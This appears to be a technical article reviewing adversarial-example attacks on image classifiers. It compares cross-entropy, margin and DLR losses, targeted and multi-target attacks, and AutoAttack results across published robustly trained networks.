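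The denominator includes the third-highest logit because the difference between the highest and second-highest logits would equal the margin whenever the network was right. The loss would then be −1 for every correctly classified image, and its gradient would be zero. With the third-highest logit, the loss lies between −1 and 0 for these images and rises as the second-highest logit approaches that of the true class. The targeted version replaces the second-highest class with the chosen class $t$. It uses the denominator $z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2$ because the original denominator would make the loss constant whenever the target was in third place.

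Dividing also changes the direction of the gradient. For a correctly classified image, and apart from a positive factor, the DLR gradient is

$$(z_y - z_{\pi_3})\,\nabla z_{\pi_2} - (z_{\pi_2} - z_{\pi_3})\,\nabla z_y - (z_y - z_{\pi_2})\,\nabla z_{\pi_3}$$

For the cat picture, the weights are +5 on dog (the runner-up), −3 on cat (the true class) and −2 on truck (third place). The attack therefore raises dog and lowers both cat and truck. Cross-entropy PGD would raise truck slightly, and margin PGD would give it no weight.

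Across 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness, Auto-PGD left an average accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. On individual networks, the margin loss left up to 21 percentage points more accuracy than DLR, and never more than 5 points less. Croce and Hein had worried that a defence could mask the margin loss's gradient by scaling its logits to extreme values. But multiplying the gradient by a constant doesn't change a signed step unless the gradient overflows or rounds to zero, so the 21-point difference more probably arises because DLR's gradient points in a different direction. DLR's direction is not always better. On Atzmon's network, where the logits are so large that cross-entropy PGD barely works, DLR left about 44% accuracy and the margin loss about 40%.

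## Are targeted attacks stronger than untargeted ones?

An image has an untargeted adversarial example exactly when it has a targeted one for at least one wrong class. Any altered image that fools the network lands in some wrong class $t$, so an attacker who had aimed at $t$ would also count it as a success. If $A_t$ is the set of permitted altered images that the network assigns to class $t$, the untargeted attacker needs any point from

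$$A = \bigcup_{t \neq y} A_t$$

and the targeted attacker needs a point from one particular $A_t$. The targeted goal is therefore harder, or at best equally hard.

In practice, targeted attacks can be stronger than untargeted ones, because attacks search for adversarial examples by following gradients and may miss some. An untargeted search can move towards a class it cannot reach and get stuck, even when a search aimed at a different class would have succeeded. A multi-target attack avoids this by trying several wrong classes in turn and keeping any success. It is still untargeted in its goal, because any wrong class counts as a success.

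### One target per image

Suppose a network with ten classes classifies every unaltered test image correctly. An attacker can change the prediction for half of the images, but only to one particular wrong class for each, so the true robust accuracy is 50%. An attack that targets one random wrong class per image will pick the class that works for only about one in nine of the vulnerable images, leaving an accuracy of about 94%. With 1,000 classes, it would leave 99.95%. Targeting the class the network considers least likely usually makes the attack even harder.

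Papers that propose attacks tend to report targeted results, and papers that propose defences tend to report untargeted ones. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) explain in a footnote to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that each kind of paper reports the stronger result. An attack that can reach a chosen class can also cause an error, and a network that resists every untargeted attack also resists every targeted one. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen published defences and counted any wrong class as a success, but they sometimes used targeted or multi-target losses because these were easier to write down.

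*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed a defence and evaluated it on ImageNet using only targeted attacks. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include many breeds of dog, and the paper followed earlier advice that confusing two similar breeds is not a meaningful error. That is a fair reason for an attacker to choose a distant target, but evaluating a defence only against such attacks makes the test easier to pass.

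Kannan and colleagues trained on unaltered and altered images together, adding a penalty on the squared difference between the logits of each image and its altered version. They used targeted attacks in training and tested with random and least-likely targets, with pixel changes limited to 16/255. The lowest accuracy under these attacks was 27.9%, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without the penalty. But no attack took more than 10 steps, and no step changed a pixel by more than 2/255. Ten such steps can move a pixel by at most 20/255, while the permitted range is 32/255 wide, so a search that starts near one end of the range cannot reach the other.

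Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released model again at the same limit. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20, the default in the released code, to 100 already lowered the accuracy considerably. They then ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps:

| Attack on the released model | Images in the chosen class | Images still correct |
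|---|---|---|
| Random target | 98.6% | 0.6% |
| Untargeted | – | 0.1% |

The model misclassified the remaining 0.8% of images in the targeted test as something other than the target class. This is why a targeted attack's success rate and the model's accuracy under that attack need not add up to 100%.

The untargeted attack reduced accuracy further, as expected, but the longer targeted attack had already broken the model. Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss surface around images was bumpier than in an undefended network, and that attacks needed more steps to succeed. So the original test failed mainly because its attack ran for too few steps, and less because of the choice of target. The fall from 27.9% to 0.6% is not a strict before-and-after comparison, because Kannan's team told Engstrom's that the published figure came from different models, which Kannan's team had not released.

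### Every target in turn

Gowal and colleagues developed the multi-target approach in an attack they named MultiTargeted. For each wrong class $t$ it runs PGD on

$$L_t = z_t - z_y$$

which is the margin loss with a fixed target in place of the current runner-up. A run succeeds as soon as $z_t$ exceeds $z_y$. It doesn't matter if a third class is ahead of both, because the network is then wrong anyway. The attack starts several times from random points for each target and stops once any run has caused an error. When there are many classes, it can restrict itself to those with the highest logits.

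Their simplest example of an untargeted failure has a single input and three classes. To put numbers on it, let the attacker choose any $x$ between −1 and 1, and let the two wrong classes, $a$ and $b$, trail or lead the true class by

$$z_a - z_y = -0.5 + 0.3x, \qquad z_b - z_y = -0.5 - 0.6x$$

Class $a$ gets closest at $x = 1$, where it is still 0.2 behind. Class $b$ leads by 0.1 at $x = -1$. The margin loss is the larger of the two expressions, so its graph is a V with its lowest point at zero. Margin PGD climbs to the right from any start above zero and fails. Half of random starts fail this way, so two starts together succeed with probability 75%. PGD targeted at $b$ moves left from every start and always succeeds. In a more extreme version by Gowal and colleagues, two untargeted starts succeed only 25% of the time.

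Cross-entropy does better than the margin in this example. Its gradient includes both wrong classes, and the logit of $b$ changes twice as fast as that of $a$. With small steps, only starts above about 0.77 move in the wrong direction, so about 89% of single starts succeed. In the three-class example of Robey and colleagues, cross-entropy was the loss that failed, so neither loss is reliable for a single untargeted search.

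For a linear network, Gowal and colleagues proved that one run per wrong class always finds the strongest attack if the set of permitted inputs is convex. Each $z_t - z_y$ is linear in the input, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck below its maximum. The largest of these maxima is the maximum of the margin loss. The margin and the cross-entropy, however, are convex functions of the input, which can have several separate peaks at the edge of the permitted set, like the two ends of the V.

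They also drew a million random linear classifiers, each with one input and three classes. When misclassification was possible, ordinary untargeted PGD with two starts achieved it 96.16% of the time. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were within reach, but only 92.39% of the time when just one was. Untargeted search therefore fails more often when fewer wrong classes are within reach, and a more robust network leaves fewer of them.

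Adversarially trained networks are fairly close to linear within the small region the attacker may use. Gowal and colleagues tested targeted and untargeted attacks on three networks, giving both kinds the same number of gradient computations. One network was trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for an image and for its altered version.

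| Network | Limit | Untargeted PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% |

If anything, the comparison favours untargeted PGD, because its optimiser, loss and step size were tuned for each network, while MultiTargeted used one fixed setting. Even so, MultiTargeted, which tries every target, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about half a point more than untargeted PGD did. On MNIST, MultiTargeted was slightly weaker. The MNIST network is far from linear around its test images, and an attack on it depends more on trying many starting points than on choosing the right target.

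Ordinary tuning lowered accuracy more than targeting did. The public leaderboard for the TRADES network listed an accuracy of 56.53% after 1,000 signed steps. A tuned untargeted attack with 20 starts of 50 steps, the same total number of steps, reduced this to 54.05%. Using 180 starts of 1,000 steps lowered it by another 0.35 points, and MultiTargeted lowered it by a further 0.63. The advantage of MultiTargeted was greater when computing time was short. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, a single start per target lowered accuracy more than hundreds of untargeted starts.

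Using targeted attacks can also change which defence looks better. On ImageNet, a network with added denoising layers looked more robust than a similar network without them under untargeted PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the denoising network had fewer reachable wrong classes, which is when an untargeted search most often fails.

MultiTargeted is not always stronger, even in theory. When the permitted set is not convex, Gowal and colleagues could construct cases in which the ordinary margin attack finds an adversarial example from more starting points than MultiTargeted does. Shifting the input slightly gave MultiTargeted the advantage.

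### AutoAttack and its nine targets

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four attacks that need no tuning. An image counts as robust only if it survives all of them.

| Part | Goal | Method | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Untargeted | Raises the loss within the limit | 1 run of 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Nine targets | Raises the loss within the limit | 9 runs of 100 steps |
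| FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) | Nine targets | Looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Untargeted | Tries random changes, using the network's scores but no gradients | 5,000 queries |

The targets are the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but only a small fraction of them on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. One reason for using targets in FAB was to reduce computation. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every logit at each step, whereas the targeted version uses only the boundary between the true class and the target.

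AutoAttack differs from a standard PGD test in both its losses and its use of targets, so a gap between their results does not show which difference caused it. Croce and Hein also ran an untargeted DLR attack, which partly separates the two effects. The table gives the accuracy of five CIFAR-10 networks: the TRADES network and those of Mądry et al., Carmon et al., Rice et al., and Kim and Wang.

| Network | Cross-entropy, untargeted | DLR, untargeted | DLR, nine targets |
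|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 46.03% | 44.28% |
| Rice and colleagues | 57.00% | 55.72% | 53.43% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 61.74% | 60.64% | 59.54% |
| TRADES | 55.28% | 54.04% | 53.10% |
| Kim and Wang | 56.64% | 48.41% | 35.93% |

On the network of Mądry and colleagues, replacing cross-entropy with DLR made the attack weaker, and accuracy fell below the cross-entropy result only when the attack was also targeted. On the next three networks, switching to DLR and targeting the attack each lowered accuracy by between about 1 and 2.3 points. On the Kim and Wang network, switching to DLR lowered accuracy by 8 points, and targeting lowered it by more than 12.

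Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted DLR attack was stronger than the untargeted one on 35 of 36 networks. On two networks from bilateral adversarial training, it lowered accuracy by nearly 7 points more than the untargeted attack did. But on MNIST the targeted attack was weaker on six of nine networks, which is consistent with the MultiTargeted result on that dataset.

These differences somewhat overstate the effect of the targets, because the untargeted DLR attack had five runs and the targeted one had nine. Gowal and colleagues gave both kinds of attack 180 long runs and found gaps of 0.46 points on the network of Mądry and colleagues and 0.63 on TRADES. The corresponding DLR gaps are 1.75 and 0.94. An untargeted attack with many long runs evidently closes much of the gap, although a few extra runs are unlikely to explain a drop of 12 points.

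On many adversarially trained networks, the nine targeted DLR runs alone lower accuracy almost as far as the full AutoAttack set does. They reduce the Carmon network's accuracy to 59.54%, and the full set reduces it to 59.53%. The other attacks in the set are meant for networks whose gradients are misleading. One such network uses an activation function that Tramèr and colleagues describe as deliberately masking gradients. Its accuracy was 32.34% under the targeted DLR attack, 20.44% under Square Attack, and 18.50% under the full set.

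Choosing targets by their logits can waste runs. In the example with one input, classes $a$ and $b$ start with equal logits, but only $b$'s rises fast enough to overtake the true class's. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) therefore divides the network's confidence in each class by the size of that class's gradient before ranking the targets. If the network is nearly linear, this favours classes that a small change can reach. The resulting attack was five times faster than AutoAttack and succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, plus several others.

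AutoAttack's running time is an obstacle on large test sets. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) timed it at 22,328 seconds on one ImageNet network, about 29 times the 766 seconds taken by 100 steps of cross-entropy PGD. This difference has encouraged work on single attacks that come close to AutoAttack's results.

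### Several losses instead of several targets

Changing an untargeted search's loss partway through is a less compute-intensive way to keep it from settling on the wrong class. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) divided 100 steps of PGD equally between two or three losses, with each stage continuing from where the last one stopped. It started each attack from the unaltered image, used no restarts, and tested 25 robust networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

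Among the single losses, the margin loss reduced accuracy more than cross-entropy on 22 of the 25 networks, tied on one and was weaker on two. The largest difference was on the GAIRAT network, where accuracy was 66.67% under cross-entropy and 60.40% under the margin loss. At the other extreme, an early CIFAR-10 network had 46.28% accuracy under cross-entropy and 47.44% under the margin loss. DLR was not stronger than the margin loss on any of the 25, although it gave lower average accuracy in Croce and Hein's earlier comparison, which included several networks with severe gradient masking. Antoniou and colleagues concluded that no single loss is reliable and that nobody can tell in advance which will work best on a given network.

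Using cross-entropy for the first half of the steps and the margin for the second half beat using either loss alone on every network. Compared with the better single loss, it lowered accuracy by an average of 1.05 points on CIFAR-10, 0.81 on CIFAR-100 and 2.08 on ImageNet. Combining the margin with DLR barely helped. Starting with cross-entropy probably helps because it gives weight to every wrong class, so it can move the image to a point where a different class is the runner-up.

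The alternating attack gets much of the benefit of targets without using any. Five of the CIFAR-10 networks it was tested on were also used to test AutoAttack. On those five, the version with all three losses used 100 steps in total and left accuracy 0.3 to 1 percentage point higher than the nine-target DLR attack, which used 900 steps.

*MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) optimises several untargeted losses at the same time. Its main version uses eight: cross-entropy, the margin, DLR, a modified cross-entropy and four losses that earlier researchers found by automated search. The attack keeps a small set of altered images for each original and, for each loss, takes the highest value that any image in the set reaches. It then increases a smooth approximation of the lowest of these values. Different images can therefore reach high values on different losses.

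With five altered images and 50 steps, this attack left accuracy 1.9 to 3.5 points lower than cross-entropy Auto-PGD with five restarts did on most of the twelve CIFAR-10 networks. It was about as strong as running Auto-PGD separately on all eight losses. The choice of losses mattered more than their number. Three of the losses from automated search did about as well as all eight, while combining the cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses did slightly worse than cross-entropy alone on the three CIFAR-10 networks where Guo and colleagues tried it. Cross-entropy, margin and DLR had worked well when Antoniou and colleagues used them one after another, so combining losses in one objective is not equivalent to alternating them.

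Guo and colleagues did not compare their attack with a multi-target one. Xie and colleagues tested four of the same CIFAR-10 networks against attacks including AutoAttack. These four networks kept 0.2 to 0.35 percentage points more accuracy under the eight-loss attack than under AutoAttack.

The attack by Xie and colleagues themselves comes closer. It uses the margin between probabilities instead of logits. With $r$ again the runner-up, the gradient is

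$$\nabla (p_r - p_y) = p_y \,\nabla \mathrm{CE} + p_r \,\nabla \log p_r$$

The first term gives the direction of untargeted cross-entropy PGD, and the second gives the direction of a targeted attack on the runner-up. Saturation makes both terms vanish, so this loss does not fix saturation. On all 29 highly ranked networks tested, where saturation is less of a concern, this loss left less accuracy than the cross-entropy, margin or DLR losses. The full attack spends its first 25 steps on one of the two probabilities alone and the other 75 on their difference. On the ten CIFAR-10 networks, it left accuracy within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's or slightly below it, and on the ImageNet network that was timed, it took about 3% as long as AutoAttack.

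Xie and colleagues then added other attacks to theirs, one at a time. Nine-target Auto-PGD helped most, lowering the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks by a further 0.05 to 0.52 percentage points. Together, the two attacks lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did on all 29 networks, in about a quarter of the time. So even a strong untargeted attack fails on a few images that can be attacked successfully by trying each wrong class as a target.

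## How large is the gap in adversarially trained networks?

On recent adversarially trained networks, accuracy is 3 to 6 percentage points higher under cross-entropy PGD than under a multi-target attack, with perturbations limited to 8/255 in L-infinity. Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured this gap in 2026 in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (APGD stands for Auto-PGD). They attacked Wide ResNets, a common type of image classifier, that Wang and colleagues released in 2023 after training them partly on images generated by a diffusion model.

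Each untargeted attack ran for 100 steps from one starting point. The multi-target attack was the targeted DLR attack from AutoAttack. Besides CIFAR-10, the datasets were SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. All networks in the table have the same 28-layer design.

| Dataset and limit | Classes | No attack | Cross-entropy, untargeted | DLR, untargeted | DLR, multi-target |
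|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 10 | 92.44% | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.29% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 10 | 95.56% | 68.27% | 66.21% | 64.02% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 100 | 72.58% | 44.06% | 39.59% | 38.81% |
| TinyImageNet, 8/255 | 200 | 65.19% | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 limit of 128/255 | 10 | 95.16% | 84.45% | 83.86% | 83.63% |

The middle attack differs from the first only in its loss, and from the last only in having no targets and fewer runs. It therefore splits each gap in two:

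| Dataset and limit | Whole gap (points) | Closed by changing the loss | Closed by trying targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2.99 | 2.05 | 0.94 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 4.25 | 2.06 | 2.19 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 5.25 | 4.47 | 0.78 |
| TinyImageNet, 8/255 | 6.15 | 4.91 | 1.24 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 limit of 128/255 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.23 |

Changing the loss closed most of the gap on every dataset except SVHN, where it closed about half. Network size made little difference. On 70-layer networks, the total gap was 2.75 points for CIFAR-10 and 5.42 points for CIFAR-100.

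Changing the loss made a difference of about 2 points on both ten-class datasets and 4.5 to 4.9 points on the datasets with 100 or 200 classes. This fits the algebra of cross-entropy, because the range of losses at which a network can be either right or wrong ends at $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. That limit rises from 2.3 for ten classes to 4.6 for 100 and 5.3 for 200. But the networks also make more mistakes on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet without any attack, so the number of classes may not fully explain the larger differences.

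The L2 gap is small partly because fewer images can be broken under the L2 limit. The multi-target attack broke 11.5% of all test images under that limit and 25.2% under the L-infinity limit. Of the images that attack broke, cross-entropy PGD missed about 7% under L2 and 12% under L-infinity, compared with 18% on TinyImageNet. The choice of loss also mattered little under L2 in older results. Croce and Hein tested five CIFAR-10 networks at an L2 limit of 0.5, and the cross-entropy and margin results differed by at most half a percentage point on each. Cross-entropy was the stronger loss on four of the five.

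These numbers may not match the difference between the usual PGD and CW columns, because DLR is not the plain margin loss. Its gradient also involves the third-ranked class. The margin loss was slightly stronger than DLR on many of the ordinary networks that Croce and Hein tested. On the network of Rice and colleagues, for example, accuracy was 55.07% under the margin loss and about 55.7% under DLR. Margin PGD might therefore have closed a little more of the gap than DLR did, but Al-Najjar and Jelasity did not run it.

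The multi-target attack also ran for 5 to 8 times as many steps as the untargeted DLR attack, so some of its advantage could come from the extra runs rather than from the targets. The extra runs probably don't explain all of it, because when Al-Najjar and Jelasity gave untargeted DLR five starts on four other published networks, the multi-target attack still lowered accuracy by 0.35 to 1.33 points more. The split also depends on changing the loss first. Measuring how much targets help without DLR would require a multi-target attack with cross-entropy.

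### Closing the gap without targets

Al-Najjar and Jelasity wanted an attack that takes as much compute as an untargeted one and works as well as a multi-target one. Auto-PGD computes a first gradient before its main loop begins. Their simplest hybrid uses cross-entropy for this first gradient and DLR for all later ones, whereas the alternating attack of Antoniou and colleagues used cross-entropy for up to half of its steps.

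The stronger version adds a few steps before the DLR stage. Each step finds the class with the tenth-highest logit, which on CIFAR-10 is the least likely class, and pushes the image away from it by raising the true class's logit relative to that class's. These steps therefore only move the image to a different starting point and are not designed to cause an error. Once the tenth-ranked classes in a batch of images stop changing between steps, the attack switches to untargeted DLR.

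| Dataset, limit 8/255 | DLR only | Cross-entropy start, then DLR | With the extra steps | Multi-target DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 68.23% | 67.67% | 67.44% | 67.29% |
| SVHN | 66.21% | 65.11% | 64.72% | 64.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.59% | 39.00% | 38.94% | 38.81% |
| TinyImageNet | 32.52% | 31.44% | 31.40% | 31.28% |

The stronger hybrid came within 0.15 points of the multi-target attack on three datasets and within 0.7 on SVHN. On CIFAR-10 it took 275 seconds, compared with 1,938 for the multi-target attack. It closed 95% of the gap between cross-entropy PGD and the multi-target attack on CIFAR-10, and 84% on SVHN, without trying any class as a target. So a different loss and a better starting point are enough to fool the network on most of the images that cross-entropy PGD misses, without a targeted attack.

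The reverse order worked badly. Starting with DLR and continuing with cross-entropy left 43.01% on CIFAR-100, not far below the 44.06% for cross-entropy alone.

A single cross-entropy gradient helps surprisingly much, perhaps because of how Auto-PGD tracks its progress. It stores the point with the highest loss found so far and returns there whenever it halves its step size. Cross-entropy is never negative, while DLR stays at or below zero as long as the network classifies the input correctly. If Auto-PGD keeps the initial cross-entropy value, no later DLR value can exceed it until the network makes an error, so the attack would keep returning to its starting point, rather like a series of restarts. Al-Najjar and Jelasity do not discuss this possibility and attribute the improvement to the better initialisation.

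They also combined each untargeted attack with the multi-target one, counting an image as robust only if it survived both. On the networks in the table, this changed the multi-target result by at most 0.05 points. The multi-target attack therefore breaks nearly every image that cross-entropy PGD breaks, and the gap consists almost entirely of images that the multi-target attack breaks and cross-entropy PGD does not. A few combined results were slightly higher than the multi-target result alone, which can only be random variation between runs and shows roughly how small that variation is.

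### Older averages

The best-known earlier comparison, by Croce and Hein, found a similar gap of 4.54 points, but for a different reason. Across 43 networks, with 100 steps and five starts for each loss, robust accuracy averaged 54.00% under cross-entropy and 49.46% under the margin loss.

Three defences account for about three quarters of the gap. A CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues had 85.58% accuracy when the attack used the cross-entropy loss and about 0.1% when it used the margin loss. Croce and Hein tested that defence with and without adversarial training, and these figures are evidently for the version without. Switching to the margin loss also lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, which has oversized logits, by about 39 points, and that of an MNIST defence by Taghanaki and colleagues from 23.83% to zero.

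Without these three, the average gap over the remaining 40 networks is about 1.2 points, but the gap varies widely. On the adversarially trained version of Pang's network, the margin loss lowered accuracy by nearly 12 points more than cross-entropy did. Cross-entropy was the stronger loss on at least eight of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255. The 2020 averages are a poor guide to the gap on an ordinary adversarially trained network because they mostly reflect how badly cross-entropy PGD can fail on broken networks.

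### Networks on which the margin attack is weaker

An early adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network is one of the exceptions. Mądry and colleagues found it one point more accurate under margin PGD than under cross-entropy PGD, although the margin attack used more steps. Croce and Hein later found the same order on a network released by that group. With 100 steps and five starts, accuracy was 44.56% under cross-entropy, about 45.6% under the margin loss and about 46.0% under DLR. Their nine-target attack lowered accuracy only to 44.28%, so cross-entropy PGD had missed very few adversarial examples on this network.

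The MNIST results of Mądry and colleagues show the effects of changing the loss and of targeting a class separately. Using 40 steps and one start for each attack, they measured 93.2% accuracy under cross-entropy PGD, 94.0% under margin PGD and 92.7% under targeted PGD. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss made the attack weaker, while targeting a class made it stronger.

The reversal is much larger when the attacker has no access to the network. Mądry and colleagues made altered images using a separately trained copy of their CIFAR-10 network and tested the original on them. Accuracy was 64.2% on images from 7-step cross-entropy PGD and 78.7% on images from margin PGD. Part of the reason may be the constant $\kappa$, which limits how far the Carlini-Wagner loss pushes the wrong class's score above the correct one's. With a small $\kappa$, the attack may stop just past the copy's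 boundary, and the original's boundary is in a different place. On MNIST, raising $\kappa$ to 50 lowered accuracy on transferred images from 97.0% to 96.4%, closing more than half of the gap to the 96.0% for cross-entropy PGD.

Two further reversals are far larger than the one-point difference on the network of Mądry and colleagues. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) tested 17 CIFAR-10 defences at 8/255, using 100 steps for every untargeted attack. On a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 45.32% under PGD and 51.49% under CW. On JARN-AT1, a defence that combines one-step adversarial training with a penalty on the network's input gradients, accuracy was 19.36% under PGD and 50.15% under CW.

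| Attack | Loss | Ordinary adversarial training | JARN-AT1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Cross-entropy | 45.32% | 19.36% |
| CW | Margin | 51.49% | 50.15% |
| Auto-PGD | DLR | 51.22% | 20.57% |
| Output Diversified Initialization | Margin | 47.23% | 19.73% |
| MultiTargeted | Margin with fixed targets | 44.67% | 17.10% |

Every other attack with a margin-type loss reduced JARN-AT1's accuracy to about 20% or lower. One of them, Output Diversified Initialization, uses the same margin loss as CW but starts with two steps in a random mixture of logit directions. The CW figure of 50.15% therefore looks like a failure of that particular run and is not evidence that JARN-AT1 resists margin attacks.

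The result for ordinary adversarial training is less clear, because DLR did almost as badly as CW. A better starting point or fixed targets closed most of the gap, so the original searches had missed altered images that existed. Untargeted margin searches may get stuck on this network. But on the network that Croce and Hein tested, the same losses left accuracy only 1 to 1.5 points higher than cross-entropy did, so a gap of 6 points is not typical of networks trained this way.

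### One network, two measurements

Results for MART, a training method that gives misclassified images more weight, provide a direct check on the CW column of Ma and colleagues, because Zhang and colleagues had also tested the released MART network. Both papers report 83.62% accuracy on unaltered images and use a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Tested by | PGD | CW | PGD minus CW |
|---|---|---|---|
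| Zhang and colleagues | 58.24% (20 steps) | 53.67% (30 steps) | +4.57 |
| Ma and colleagues | 55.84% (100 steps, five starts) | 56.09% (100 steps) | −0.25 |

The network is 4.6 points less accurate under the margin attack in the first row, but the two attacks are equally strong in the second.

The number of steps and starts can explain the difference in the PGD column. Both papers used PGD steps of a tenth of the limit, or 0.8 colour levels, so twenty steps cover 16 levels, exactly the width of the permitted range. A search that starts near the wrong edge can only just reach the other one, with no steps left to change direction. An attack with 100 steps and five starts should find more errors, and it found 2.4 points more.

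In the CW column, accuracy is 2.4 points higher for Ma and colleagues than for Zhang and colleagues, even though Ma and colleagues used more than three times as many steps. More steps on the same loss should not raise accuracy. Ma and colleagues don't state the number of starts or the step size for CW, but a different step size is unlikely to be the cause. Croce and Hein tried several step sizes with the margin loss, and on most of the networks they tested this way, changing the step from a tenth to a quarter of the limit moved accuracy by about 0.1 points.

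Further evidence comes from networks that Ma and colleagues tested and Croce and Hein almost certainly tested too. The accuracies on unaltered images match to two decimal places, and one of Croce and Hein's settings for plain PGD was the same as that of Ma and colleagues, with 100 steps, five starts and steps of a tenth of the limit.

| Network | Cross-entropy, Croce and Hein | PGD, Ma and colleagues | Margin, Croce and Hein | CW, Ma and colleagues |
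|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.01% | 61.99% | 60.73% | 62.25% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 57.24% | 57.53% | 56.44% | 57.57% |
| TRADES | 55.28% | 54.98% | 54.05% | 55.07% |
| Kim and Wang | 59.16% | 60.61% | 56.85% | 60.68% |
| Zhang and Wang | 67.38% | 69.35% | 55.98% | 69.56% |

The two cross-entropy columns agree to within 2 points, and on the first three networks to within 0.3. Ma and colleagues' CW figures are higher than Croce and Hein's margin figures on every network, by 1 to almost 14 points. They are also within 0.3 points of Ma and colleagues' own PGD figures on 14 of the 17 defences. A difference in implementation seems the most likely explanation, although neither paper on MART identifies one. Ma and colleagues' "CW" attack was weaker than margin PGD usually is, so both of their large reversals should be discounted. The one-point reversal on the network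 of Mądry and colleagues is more reliable, because two groups measured it separately.

A failed attack can only make accuracy look too high, so the lower figure for each loss is the better estimate for the MART network. Those figures are 55.84% under cross-entropy and 53.67% under the margin loss, a gap of about 2 points. The gap might grow a little if the margin attack also had 100 steps and five starts. About half of Zhang and colleagues' 4.6-point gap therefore came from a short PGD run.

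### What new training methods gain under each attack

The gap varies between networks, so an evaluator can't rely on PGD alone to decide which of two training methods is better. Zhang and colleagues report results under PGD-20 and 30-step margin PGD for several methods, so we can compare each method with the one it was meant to improve. Their own early-stopping method is called friendly adversarial training. They trained some networks with a perturbation limit of 16/255 instead of 8/255, and tested all of them at about 8/255.

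| Method | Compared with | Change under PGD-20 (points) | Change under margin PGD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum adversarial training | Ordinary adversarial training | +0.26 | −4.52 |
| Dynamic adversarial training | Ordinary adversarial training | +2.90 | +0.47 |
| Friendly, limit 8/255 | Ordinary adversarial training | +0.33 | +0.02 |
| Friendly, limit 16/255 | Ordinary adversarial training | +4.06 | +1.85 |
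| Friendly with TRADES, limit 16/255 | TRADES | +0.49 | −0.10 |
| Friendly with MART, limit 16/255 | MART | +0.89 | −0.82 |

Curriculum and dynamic adversarial training both start with weaker attacks and strengthen them during training. Curriculum training looks as good as the ordinary method under PGD but is 4.5 points worse under margin PGD. Dynamic training and friendly adversarial training with the larger limit improve on the ordinary method under both attacks, but their gains under margin PGD are less than half as large. In every row, the result relative to the ordinary method is more favourable under PGD.

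The first four rows of the table may mix attack programs, because the figures for ordinary adversarial training were published by Mądry and colleagues and then copied from one paper to the next. The last two rows are more reliable because Zhang and colleagues attacked both networks themselves, but the differences there are small. The friendly MART networks had a standard deviation of 0.46 points under margin PGD over three training runs, and there was only one released MART network to compare them with, so the loss of 0.82 points could be partly due to chance.

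A column of PGD results does not show these changes, and researchers still rely on PGD when designing new training methods. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes mixing the network's weights from before and after each pass through the training data, so that the decision boundary changes more smoothly. The paper motivates the idea with an artificial two-class dataset and uses PGD to measure robustness on it. With two classes, cross-entropy and the margin loss lead to the same signed steps, so the example could not have exposed a gap between them. The paper lists PGD, C&W and AutoAttack as established tests, but it describes C&W only as an optimisation-based method, which would fit either meaning of the name.

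In *AdaGAT*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) train a small guide network alongside the larger network they want to make robust. They found that the larger network does best when the guide's accuracy on unaltered images stays within a certain range, which they located by measuring the larger network's accuracy under PGD-20 every ten passes through the data. A different range might be best under a stronger attack. This risk is greatest on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two of AdaGAT's three datasets, where cross-entropy PGD overestimated robust accuracy by 5 to 6 points on the networks that Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested.

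## Does a network learn to resist only the attack it was trained on?

A common explanation for the gap is that a network trained on cross-entropy PGD examples learns to resist that attack in particular. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), which compares two robust training methods, repeats this view and calls the effect overfitting to specific types of attack. Such a network would resist PGD but still fail under attacks not used in training.

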